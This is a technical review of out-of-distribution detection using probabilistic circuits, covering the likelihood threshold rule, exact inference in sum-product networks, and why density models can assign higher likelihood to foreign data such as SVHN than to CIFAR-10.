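# Out-of-Distribution Detection with Probabilistic Circuits and the Limits of Likelihood Thresholds

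## Out-of-distribution inputs and the likelihood threshold rule

A machine-learning model's measured accuracy is a guide only to its performance on new inputs from the probability distribution that produced its training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection is the task of telling the two apart while the system is in use, usually so that it can decline to answer, hand the case to a person or fall back on a safe default.

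Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car's traffic-sign detector that was built for the European market and encounters a Chinese sign. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". It computes p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, and these probabilities must sum to one over the European signs. The classifier can therefore assign nearly all of the probability to a single wrong sign.

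A classifier's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an input is familiar. Louizos and Welling found that rotating a handwritten digit can make a network predict a different digit with high confidence. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites this result as motivation. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives a digit classifier pictures of clothing and measures the predictive entropy, which is how spread out the class probabilities are. Some of the clothing gets very low entropy, and some real digits get high entropy. This is one reason to use p(x), which describes how probable the input is regardless of its label, instead of p(y|x).

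### New content and new appearance

Researchers call new content, such as the Chinese sign, semantic shift. They call familiar content with a new appearance, such as a European stop sign at night or through a blurred camera, covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the relation between image and label the same, and semantic shift as a change that adds labels missing from the training data.

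Whether a detector should react to both is a matter of convention, and the conventions conflict. *COOkeD* (2025) counts an input with a changed appearance as ID, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls for a detector for each. One would flag a bicycle as an unknown concept, and the other would flag night-time driving, where the categories are familiar but performance may drop. Under the definition by source above, both kinds of input are OOD if the training data contained neither.

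This matters more for p(x) than for most scores, because p(x) does not use labels and so cannot separate the two kinds of change. Whether a density-based detector is right to flag every night-time photograph depends on which convention is used. Images with similar pixels can also differ in content. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to the other cats.

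### The benchmark form

Most experiments use a pair of public image collections instead of data from the road. The experimenter fits a model to the training images of one collection, then computes a score for held-out images from the same collection, which count as ID, and for images from the other collection, which count as OOD. A detector is judged by how well its score separates the two sets.

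Five image datasets recur in these experiments. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, shoes and bags in the same format. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains 32×32 colour pictures of house-number digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of the same size in ten classes of animals and vehicles. LSUN is a large collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, which experimenters shrink to 32×32. A density over the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image cannot be evaluated on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so experimenters usually pair MNIST with Fashion-MNIST and SVHN with CIFAR-10.

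These pairs are easy for a person, who would not mistake a sandal for a seven. *COOkeD* would class most of them as far-OOD, where both content and appearance change. Near-OOD pairs, where only the content differs, are harder.

### Densities, scores and error rates

For a continuous quantity such as a temperature, the chance of any one exact value is zero. A model therefore assigns each value a density p(x), and the area under the density curve between two values is the probability of landing between them. An image has one dimension per pixel value, and the probability of a region Ω in that space is the integral of p(x) over Ω. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one. For example, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches about 4 at its centre. If the pixels take only a fixed set of values, a model can assign probabilities instead of densities. The likelihood of an input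 is the density or probability that the trained model assigns to it.

Image likelihoods are inconveniently small. For example, a model that treats every pixel as a fair coin toss gives each possible image of 784 black or white pixels a likelihood of 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. The log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the likelihood, is easier to work with, at about −543 nats. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, taking it doesn't change the ranking of inputs.

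A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. It flags the input as OOD if the log-likelihood is too low or, when the score is predictive entropy, if the entropy is too high. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Most papers call these the false-positive and true-positive rates, which can be confusing because some papers, including *ImageNet-OOD*, treat ID as the positive class.

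Suppose three ID inputs have log-likelihoods of −90, −100 and −120, and two OOD inputs have −110 and −150. A threshold of −105 flags both OOD inputs and one of the three ID inputs, so the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 33%. Lowering the threshold to −130 removes the false alarm but misses one of the OOD inputs. Neither rate depends on how common OOD inputs are, so an operator cannot work out from these rates alone what share of the alarms will be correct.

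To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this area is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input and a random ID input in the right order, with ties counting one half. The example contains six such pairs, and the ID input has the higher log-likelihood in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information but ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

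### One input or a batch

The discussion so far concerns single inputs. A different task is to test whether a batch of inputs as a whole came from the training distribution. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) study this task in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They represent the training data with a probabilistic circuit, a density model that computes likelihoods exactly, and test the hypothesis P = Q, where P is the distribution the circuit represents and Q is the unknown distribution that produced the batch.

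A batch of images can be very unlikely even if each image in it is ordinary. For example, any handwritten seven is an ordinary MNIST image, but a hundred random draws from MNIST would almost never all be sevens.

Batches also make detection easier, sometimes much easier. Suppose log-likelihoods are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 and a mean of −300 for ID inputs and −320 for OOD inputs. For single inputs, the two distributions overlap heavily and the AUROC is about 0.64. The average over 100 independent inputs has a standard deviation of only 4, so the same gap of 20 is five standard deviations wide and the AUROC is above 0.999. The model and the shift are the same in both cases, so a high AUROC for batches is not evidence that a detector can classify a single image reliably.

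### The rule and where it came from

The simplest detector built on a density model is a single line:

flag x if log p(x) < t.

The usual citation for the likelihood threshold rule is Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, a 1993 conference paper with a 1994 journal version. Bishop addressed the industrial problem of showing that a trained network will remain reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of error, described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first proposing generative models (models of the inputs themselves) for OOD detection, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood as the decision rule.

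Calling Bishop the first to use a density threshold is probably too simple. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) traces interest in anomalies back to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) lists Barnett, Tarassenko and Parra alongside Bishop as users of a density threshold in the 1990s. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, published the same year as Bishop's journal paper, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states of a system, drew a novelty boundary around them, and used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

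Later work took from Bishop the pairing of two models, in which a density model screens the inputs and the classifier answers only for those that pass. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) reason that where p(x) is low, the classifier probably had too few training examples to make a reliable decision. The rule has hardly changed since. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) still give the natural approach as accepting x if log p(x) is larger than a threshold.

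The likelihood threshold rule is appealing partly because t can be set without OOD examples. According to *AP-OOD* (2026), evaluations typically choose the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of a held-out ID set. With 1,000 held-out inputs, that means sorting them by log-likelihood and setting t just above the fiftieth-lowest value. The false-alarm rate on further ID inputs will then be close to 5%, however good or bad the density model is. This procedure doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate on OOD inputs, so a separate argument is needed to show that the rule will detect them.

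### Four premises

The argument is seldom written out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. The trained model's density is close to the density of the data.
2. Foreign inputs land where the density of the data is low.
3. Familiar inputs land where it is high.
4. One cutoff separates the two.

If all four premises hold, the rule flags foreign inputs and accepts familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that the rule fails for several well-known pairs of image collections, so at least one premise must be false for those pairs.

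Training does push the model's density towards that of the data. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that give the training examples the highest average log-likelihood. Write p* for the density of the data and H(p*) for its entropy, a constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two densities agree, is then

KL(p* ‖ p) = −H(p*) − E[log p(x)],

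where the average E runs over inputs from p*. Raising the average log-likelihood therefore lowers the mismatch. But the average runs over familiar inputs only. For the premise to hold in the sense the rule requires, the model must also be accurate in the sparse regions where training examples hardly ever fall. A probabilistic circuit's exactness is no help with this: it settles what the model's density is at x, and leaves open whether the data's density is anything like it.

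The likelihood threshold rule does not require an exact density estimate. Errors in the estimate do no harm if they preserve the ranking of inputs, and a detector with a fixed cutoff needs only the boundary of the region where the density exceeds that cutoff. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* says that density estimation generally needs the most samples of any method for finding that boundary, because it amounts to estimating the boundaries for every possible cutoff at once.

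The likelihood threshold rule assumes that OOD inputs fall where the training distribution has low density. Some papers make this true by definition. *AP-OOD*, for example, defines an input as OOD when its density under the ID distribution is below a threshold. Benchmarks instead label an image by the dataset it came from, so the assumption holds only if images from the other dataset fall outside the regions where the training distribution is dense. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that many classic methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread uniformly over the input space. If they were, and ID data filled only a small part of that space, almost every anomaly would fall outside that part. Images of house numbers are not spread uniformly over the input space, so the low-density assumption needs some other justification for them.

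The matching claim about familiar inputs rests on what the review calls the concentration assumption, that some small region of high density holds most of the normal data. A bell curve, for example, extends to infinity in both directions, but about 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The claim requires most ID inputs to have high density, not just for the densest point to look familiar. Exceptions are tolerable if they are few. For example, if the normal data are images of cats and the rule flags a cat of a rare breed, that adds one false alarm.

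The rule also uses a single cutoff, t, for the whole input space, although a likelihood that is low for one kind of input may be high for another. Suppose a model of clothing images assigns log-likelihoods around −300 to sandals, around −400 to coats, and around −350 to foreign images that look a little like sandals. Every foreign image is less likely than the sandals it resembles, but a cutoff low enough to accept the coats also accepts the foreign images, and one high enough to catch the foreign images flags every coat. The rule works only if the least likely kinds of familiar input, apart from the few that the false-alarm rate allows for, are still more likely than the most likely kinds of foreign input.

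## How a probabilistic circuit computes an exact likelihood

A probabilistic circuit (PC) is a graph that computes p(x) by adding and multiplying simpler probabilities. It has three kinds of node. An input node, or leaf, holds a simple distribution over one or a few variables, such as the chance that a given pixel is white. A product node multiplies the values of its children, which are the nodes that feed into it. A sum node multiplies the value of each child by a weight and adds the results. The weights are never negative and normally add up to one. The value at the top node, the root, is the likelihood of the whole input.

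Every node also has a scope, the set of variables it describes. A leaf for pixel 12 has only pixel 12 in its scope, and the scope of a sum or product node is the union of its children's scopes. The root's scope contains every variable.

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes "probabilistic circuit" as a fairly new umbrella term for models that researchers had developed separately for decades. The best-known of them is the sum-product network (SPN), which Poon and Domingos introduced in 2011.

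### A circuit over two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, X1 and X2, each either white (1) or black (0). The root is a sum node over two product nodes, and each product node has one leaf per pixel:

| | Weight at the root | P(X1=1) | P(X2=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second product | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A leaf returns the probability in the table if its pixel is white, and one minus that probability if its pixel is black. The four possible images get these likelihoods:

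p(1,1) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.456

p(1,0) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.164

p(0,1) = 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144

p(0,0) = 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.236

The probabilities add up to exactly one. The log-likelihoods run from −0.79 for (1,1) to −1.94 for (0,1), so a detector with a threshold of −1.9 would flag (0,1) and accept the rest.

Now suppose the second pixel is missing. To get the probability that the first pixel is white whatever the second one is, set both X2 leaves to 1 and evaluate the circuit as before:

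p(X1=1) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.62

This is the marginal probability of X1=1, which equals p(1,1) + p(1,0). The shortcut saves nothing with two pixels, but if 400 black-or-white pixels were missing from an MNIST image, the direct sum would have 2⁴⁰⁰ terms, or about 10¹²⁰, while the circuit would still need only one pass. Dividing one such result by another gives a conditional probability. For example, if the first pixel is white, the second is white with probability 0.456/0.62, or about 0.74.

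Without that information, the second pixel is white with probability 0.60. The two pixels are therefore dependent, although they are independent within each product node. The dependence comes from the root, because a white first pixel makes it more probable that the image came from the first product, where a white second pixel is also more probable. A circuit is in effect a mixture of mixtures, and all of its dependence between variables comes from its sum nodes.

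In practice the software works with log-likelihoods, so products become additions. For a sum, it factors out the largest child first. If two children have log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −1,002 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is −1,000 + log(0.6 + 0.4e⁻²), or about −1,000.4. The best-fitting child almost determines the result. This matters for OOD detection because an image can get a high likelihood without resembling most of the training data, as long as one combination of leaves with a reasonable weight fits it well.

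### What the structural conditions guarantee

The calculation above relies on the circuit being smooth and decomposable. A circuit is smooth if the children of every sum node have the same scope, and decomposable if the children of every product node have scopes that do not overlap. The term SPN usually refers to a circuit with both properties.

If a circuit breaks these conditions, its likelihoods may not add up to 1. Suppose the second child of the root were a single leaf over X1, with no leaf over X2. The circuit would count that leaf's probability once for a white second pixel and again for a black one, so the four likelihoods would add up to 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Or suppose a product node multiplied two leaves over the same pixel, with P(X1=1) equal to 0.9 and 0.2. It would return 0.18 for white and 0.08 for black, which add up to 0.26. Setting both leaves to 1 would give 1 instead of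 0.26, so the shortcut for missing pixels would fail too.

If both conditions hold and the weights of each sum node add up to one, every node is a proper probability distribution over its scope. The circuit then computes exact likelihoods, marginals and conditionals in time proportional to the number of edges in the graph. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) requires only smoothness for likelihoods and adds decomposability for marginals and conditionals. The requirement for likelihoods seems slightly too weak. Any circuit can compute a number in one pass, but that number is a likelihood only if the circuit's outputs total one over all possible inputs, and the example with two leaves over one pixel shows that smoothness doesn't ensure this.

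Structured decomposability is a stricter condition that also requires any two product nodes with the same scope to split it in the same way. If one node splits four pixels into {1,2} and {3,4}, another may not split them into {1,3} and {2,4}. This condition allows circuits to be multiplied together. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* that if two circuits split their variables compatibly, an algorithm can build their product as a new circuit in time proportional to the product of their sizes. For example, multiplying the two-pixel circuit by itself gives a circuit with four product nodes. Its total over all images, 0.311, is the probability that two random images from the model are identical. Such calculations are useful for comparing whole distributions, but a likelihood threshold does not require them.

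A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node is nonzero. If a circuit is both deterministic and decomposable, the most probable input can be found easily by replacing every sum with a maximum. Without determinism, this method can return the wrong input. Suppose a variable has three possible values, one component gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are equal. The middle value is the most probable, at 0.4, but the method returns one of the outer values, which have a probability of only 0.3. The two-pixel circuit is not deterministic either, since both of its products are nonzero for every image.

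Circuits with these guarantees can approximate any density, but Peharz notes that some distributions that another kind of model can describe compactly need an exponentially large circuit. Peharz also says that exact inference is "garbage in, garbage out" when the model differs too much from reality.

### Training and the mixed objective

Circuits are usually trained by maximum likelihood, and expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard method for this. *Einsum Networks* (Peharz, Lang et al., 2020) describes how to run EM on large circuits. A single step is small enough to do by hand.

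Suppose the training set for the two-pixel circuit is (1,1), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0). EM first computes the share of each example's likelihood that comes from the first product. This share is 0.432/0.456, or 95%, for each (1,1), 66% for (1,0) and 5% for (0,0). The average share, 0.65, becomes the first product's new weight. EM updates the leaves in the same way, counting each example in proportion to its share, so P(X1=1) in the first product rises from 0.9 to 0.98. After one full update, the average log-likelihood rises from −1.21 to −1.07.

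The likelihood of (0,1), which is not in the training set, has meanwhile fallen from 0.144 to 0.027. The probabilities of all possible images must sum to one, so giving more to the training examples takes some away from other images, which makes the likelihood threshold rule look promising. In this two-pixel example, the probability could hardly have come from anywhere but the one unseen image, but when images have 784 pixels, nearly all possible images are unseen, and maximum likelihood does not control which of them lose probability.

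*Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Trapp and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much simpler way to build circuits, the RAT-SPN (random tensorized sum-product network). Earlier methods required designing the graph by hand or learning it from data. To build a RAT-SPN, the method splits the variables at random into two halves, splits each half again down to a chosen depth, and repeats the procedure several times. It then attaches a group of leaves or sum nodes to each set of variables. The resulting circuit trains like an ordinary neural network, by gradient descent on a graphics card.

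RAT-SPNs have one root for each class, so that the root for "seven" computes p(x | seven). The training objective to minimise mixes two aims:

O = λ·CE + (1 − λ)·nLL

CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y|x) for the correct labels. The term nLL is the average negative log-likelihood of an image under the root for its own class, divided by the number of pixels. The circuit learns only the density when λ = 0 and only to classify when λ = 1. Peharz and colleagues say that nobody can expect the distribution over images to be faithful to the data when λ = 1.

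Their outlier tests used λ = 0.2, which gives the generative term, the log-likelihood, the larger coefficient of 0.8. That term is also divided by the number of pixels, so on a 784-pixel image one nat of cross-entropy counts 0.2 and one nat of log-likelihood counts 0.8/784. A nat of cross-entropy therefore weighs 196 times as much. Log-likelihoods vary by hundreds of nats and cross-entropies by a few at most, which offsets much of this difference.

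### One circuit, two scores

The class roots give both of the quantities that a detector might threshold. With a prior probability p(y) for each class,

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y), and p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x).

A single pass through the circuit gives both the input likelihood and the class prediction, from which we can compute the predictive entropy. Likelihood and entropy are easy to confuse because they come from the same pass, but they respond to different things.

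If the first product in the two-pixel circuit represents class A and the second represents class B, with the weights 0.6 and 0.4 as the prior, the image (1,1) belongs to class A with probability 0.95. Suppose the image also has a third pixel, which is white in only 1% of images in either class. The likelihood is 0.451 if that pixel is black and 0.0046, or 99 times lower, if it is white. The class probabilities are the same in both cases because the third pixel multiplies each class's likelihood by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A rare feature can therefore lower the likelihood without changing the predictive entropy.

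Conversely, an input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. The images (1,0) and (0,0) have fairly similar likelihoods in the original circuit, 0.164 and 0.236. But (1,0) could plausibly belong to either class, and its predictive entropy is 0.64 nats, compared with 0.20 for (0,0).

### How other density models compare

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image by drawing a random code z and using a neural network to turn the code into a distribution over images. The likelihood p(x) of an image x is an average over every possible code, and for a neural network that average has no formula. VAEs therefore compute a lower bound on log p(x), using a second network, the encoder, to estimate which codes could have produced the image. The gap between the bound and log p(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the encoder's distribution over codes to the true distribution over codes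 given the image.

This gap makes low scores ambiguous in OOD detection. The encoder was trained only on ID images, so its estimates may be much worse on OOD images. If an OOD image gets a low score, the model's density may be low there, or the bound may be loose. A circuit avoids this ambiguity because it computes the likelihood exactly.

Normalizing flows avoid it too. A flow passes the image through a series of invertible transformations until it follows a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in each dimension, and gets an exact density by correcting for how much the transformations stretch or compress space. But a flow can't easily compute a marginal, because every output of the transformations may depend on every pixel. Autoregressive models, which predict each pixel from the ones before it, also compute exact likelihoods, but they handle missing pixels only when those pixels come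 last in the model's fixed ordering.

Circuits are unusual among density models more for their exact marginals than for their exact likelihoods. Peharz and colleagues demonstrated the practical benefit of exact marginals by deleting random pixels from MNIST test images. The RAT-SPN with λ = 0.2 classified 97.6% of the complete images correctly, slightly below the best ordinary network's 98.3%, but it was far more accurate once more than 60% of the pixels were gone. A detector could score incomplete inputs in the same way, although a likelihood over fewer pixels would need a different threshold. For complete inputs, which most benchmarks use, a flow's score is as exact as a circuit's, so exactness alone is no reason to expect circuits to be better detectors than flows.

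### The 2018 test on MNIST

Some experimental evidence nevertheless supported circuits. The RAT-SPN paper reports two tests of the input likelihood p(x) in a section entitled "SPNs know what they don't know".

Peharz and colleagues first looked for unusual images within familiar data. They computed log-likelihoods for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets, each with a circuit trained on the matching dataset. After looking at the histograms, they labeled images below −2000 as outliers and images above −850 as inliers. These were very roughly the least likely and most likely 5% of images. From each group, they displayed the first ten images the circuit had classified correctly and the first ten it had misclassified.

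The outlying digits looked peculiar, and the authors could not read two of them. The misclassified inliers were mostly ambiguous digits, such as twos that looked like sevens, which have the combination of high likelihood and uncertain class described above. In Fashion-MNIST, the outliers were low-contrast pictures that filled the frame. A garment photographed at low contrast is still a garment, so the score apparently depended on appearance at least as much as on content.

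In the second test, the authors used the MNIST circuit to compute log-likelihoods for MNIST test images and for images from two other datasets, which they converted to MNIST's format. These were SVHN, which contains house numbers, and SEMEION, another collection of handwritten digits. The histogram for MNIST was clearly separate from those for the other two datasets, even on a logarithmic vertical axis, which would have made a small overlap visible.

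The circuit's p(x) is a weighted sum over its class outputs, so the signal could have come from the classifier rather than the density. As a control, the authors computed the same sum from the outputs of an ordinary neural network trained on MNIST and called the result a "mock-likelihood". Its histograms were wider for the foreign images but overlapped heavily with those for MNIST, which makes it unlikely that summing the outputs of just any classifier would have worked as well.

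The result is much narrower than the section title suggests, though. The paper reports no AUROC, detection rate or false-alarm rate for the test, which did not use the two cutoffs. Both foreign datasets consist of digits, so the test covered new appearance but not new content, such as clothing. Every comparison with foreign data also used a model trained on MNIST. No circuit was trained on SVHN and tested on another dataset, so the experiment could not show whether the separation depends on which dataset is used for training.

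The choice of leaves also makes the separation less surprising. They were Gaussian distributions with every variance fixed at 1, because learning the variances gave worse results. No 784-pixel image can then have a log-likelihood above −392 × log(2π), or about −720. Each combination of leaves has a mean image, and the log-density under that combination falls below −720 by half the squared distance between the input and the mean image. The score therefore roughly measures how close the input is to the nearest mean image. Most of an MNIST image is solid black background, so a greyscale street photograph would probably be far from every mean image. A model that learns its variances has no such upper limit and can give some regions very high densities.

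The claim also appears in the conference version, Peharz, Vergari and colleagues (2020), *Random Sum-Product Networks*, where the abstract still describes the models as having "well-calibrated uncertainties" and being able to detect anomalies. Calibration normally means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which separated histograms of p(x) do not measure. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* points out that maximum-likelihood training doesn't guarantee calibrated class predictions either.

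### Einsum Networks and larger circuits

Training a circuit on SVHN was hard in 2018 because the software was slow. Peharz later estimated that RAT-SPNs ran about 50 times slower than comparable neural networks. Einsum Networks largely removed this obstacle by training roughly 10 to 100 times faster than two earlier circuit libraries. They group the nodes into layers and compute each pair of product and sum layers with one large tensor operation, called an einsum, which graphics cards run efficiently.

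With this speed, the 2020 paper trained circuits on SVHN and on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The researchers believed that no one had trained circuits at that scale before. For SVHN, they sorted 581,000 images into 100 clusters, trained one circuit per cluster and joined the circuits under a single sum node. This took five hours on one graphics card. They judged the results by generating new images and filling in missing halves of test images.

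*Einsum Networks* did not test OOD detection and should not count as evidence for it. The paper mentions outliers once, in its introduction, which lists outlier detection as a possible use of the densities that flows and autoregressive models compute. It contributed indirectly by letting researchers train circuits on SVHN as well as test them on it. In 2023 Ventola and colleagues reported that standard circuits detected OOD data poorly.

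OOD detection still appears in lists of uses for circuits. An ICLR Blogposts post that describes the 2023 result also includes it in a table of uses for exact likelihoods. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) lists it among the applications that need reliable probabilistic reasoning. A circuit can compute the score, but whether the score separates in-distribution from OOD inputs depends partly on how well the circuit has learned the data.

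Making circuits larger has helped with that to some extent. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced the dense weight matrices in sum layers with sparse, structured ones. They report state-of-the-art results on two text benchmarks and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and their circuits match earlier ones with substantially less computation.

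Making circuits larger brings diminishing returns, however. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, trained tree-shaped circuits on 16×16 crops of ImageNet pictures and varied the number of states, which is roughly the number of components that each sum node can mix. They measured how many bits of information one part of a crop carries about the rest. A sum node with h components can represent at most log₂ h bits of this information, so the limit for the largest circuits, with 2,048 states, was 11 bits, but they learned 3.62 on average. Shao and Liu estimate that the real images contain at least 8.37 bits.

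These circuits compute exact likelihoods, but for a model that captures less than half of the dependence in the pictures. Each doubling of the number of states added only 0.23 bits on average. At that rate, reaching 8.37 bits would take about twenty more doublings, or billions of states.

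## When foreign data receive higher likelihood than the training data

The likelihood threshold rule works only if foreign inputs fall where the data density is low. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found, to the surprise of many researchers, that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. This case, in which OOD data receive higher likelihood than ID data, is called likelihood inversion.

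Most of the experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. These are the averages on held-out images:

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
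| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

SVHN's advantage of 1.075 bits per pixel value adds up to about 2,290 nats over the 3,072 values of a colour image. The whole SVHN histogram lay to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so outliers did not cause the advantage.

A Glow trained on the face photographs of CelebA also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10. A VAE and the autoregressive model PixelCNN also showed inversion on the two pairs in the table.

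Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for a fault in the flow. SVHN's advantage came from the flow's correction for stretching, so they trained a version of Glow in which the correction is the same for every image, but the inversion remained. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference.

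Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods, averaging 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. A detector with a likelihood threshold would therefore accept them more readily than photographs of dogs, a class in CIFAR-10.

### The inversion runs in one direction

A Glow trained on SVHN does not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Later papers measured both directions with several kinds of model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, used Glow and an older flow called RealNVP. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, used a flow and a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used a residual flow, which has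 a different architecture from Glow. The AUROCs of the plain likelihood score were:

| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Glow (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.055 | 0.991 |
| RealNVP (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.060 | 0.984 |
| Flow (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.064 | 0.996 |
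| Residual flow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.026 | 0.997 |

The figure was 0.064 for Glow trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. An AUROC of 0.055 means that the score ranks only about one pair in 18 correctly.

Flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high, instead of too low, would raise Glow's first AUROC from 0.055 to 0.945 but lower the second from 0.991 to 0.009. An operator who does not know what foreign inputs will look like can't tell which rule to use.

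The asymmetry also weakens the 2018 evidence for circuits, because Peharz and colleagues trained their circuit on MNIST, and flows trained on MNIST also detect foreign data well. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a Glow trained on MNIST separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST with an AUROC of 0.9996, while a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST scored only 0.133 with MNIST as the foreign data.

The result depends on more than the choice of datasets. Kim and Yoon list training on Fashion-MNIST and testing on MNIST among the known failures, but their residual flow scored 0.88 on this pair, which is not an inversion.

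### The entropy account

The formula that ties the average log-likelihood of familiar data to the Kullback–Leibler divergence holds for foreign data too, and it explains how inversion can happen even with a good model. With q for the distribution of the foreign data and p for the density of the model, it reads

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p).

H(q) is the entropy of the foreign inputs, or roughly how varied they are. It has nothing to do with predictive entropy. If the model matches the familiar distribution perfectly, familiar inputs have an average log-likelihood of −H(p). Foreign inputs therefore win on average whenever

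H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) < H(p).

Distance from p lowers the likelihood of foreign data, but being less varied than p can more than offset this. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) proposed this explanation of the 2018 results in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. House numbers are clearly less varied than photographs of dogs, trucks and ships, and digits are less varied than clothing. The account also explains the asymmetry, because swapping the two datasets makes the entropy difference help the detector instead of hindering it.

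The entropy of CIFAR-10 can't be measured directly, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not try, but the 2018 figures do give a lower bound on the divergence between SVHN and the model trained on CIFAR-10. The average bits per dimension under any model can't be lower than the entropy of the data, apart from sampling error. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057, so SVHN's entropy is at most about that. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 on the same images, so its divergence from SVHN is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats per image. Despite this large divergence, the model assigned higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

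### The calculation for a circuit

The argument is easy to check with independent Gaussians. Suppose each familiar input consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, and p is exactly that distribution. Foreign inputs are the same except that each value has variance 0.25, which makes them noise at half the contrast.

The log-density of a single value x under p is −½ log(2π) − x²/2. The first term is constant, so the average log-density depends only on the average of x², which is 1 for familiar inputs and 0.25 for foreign ones. The average log-density of foreign inputs is therefore higher by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 nats per value, or 1,152 nats over all 3,072 values.

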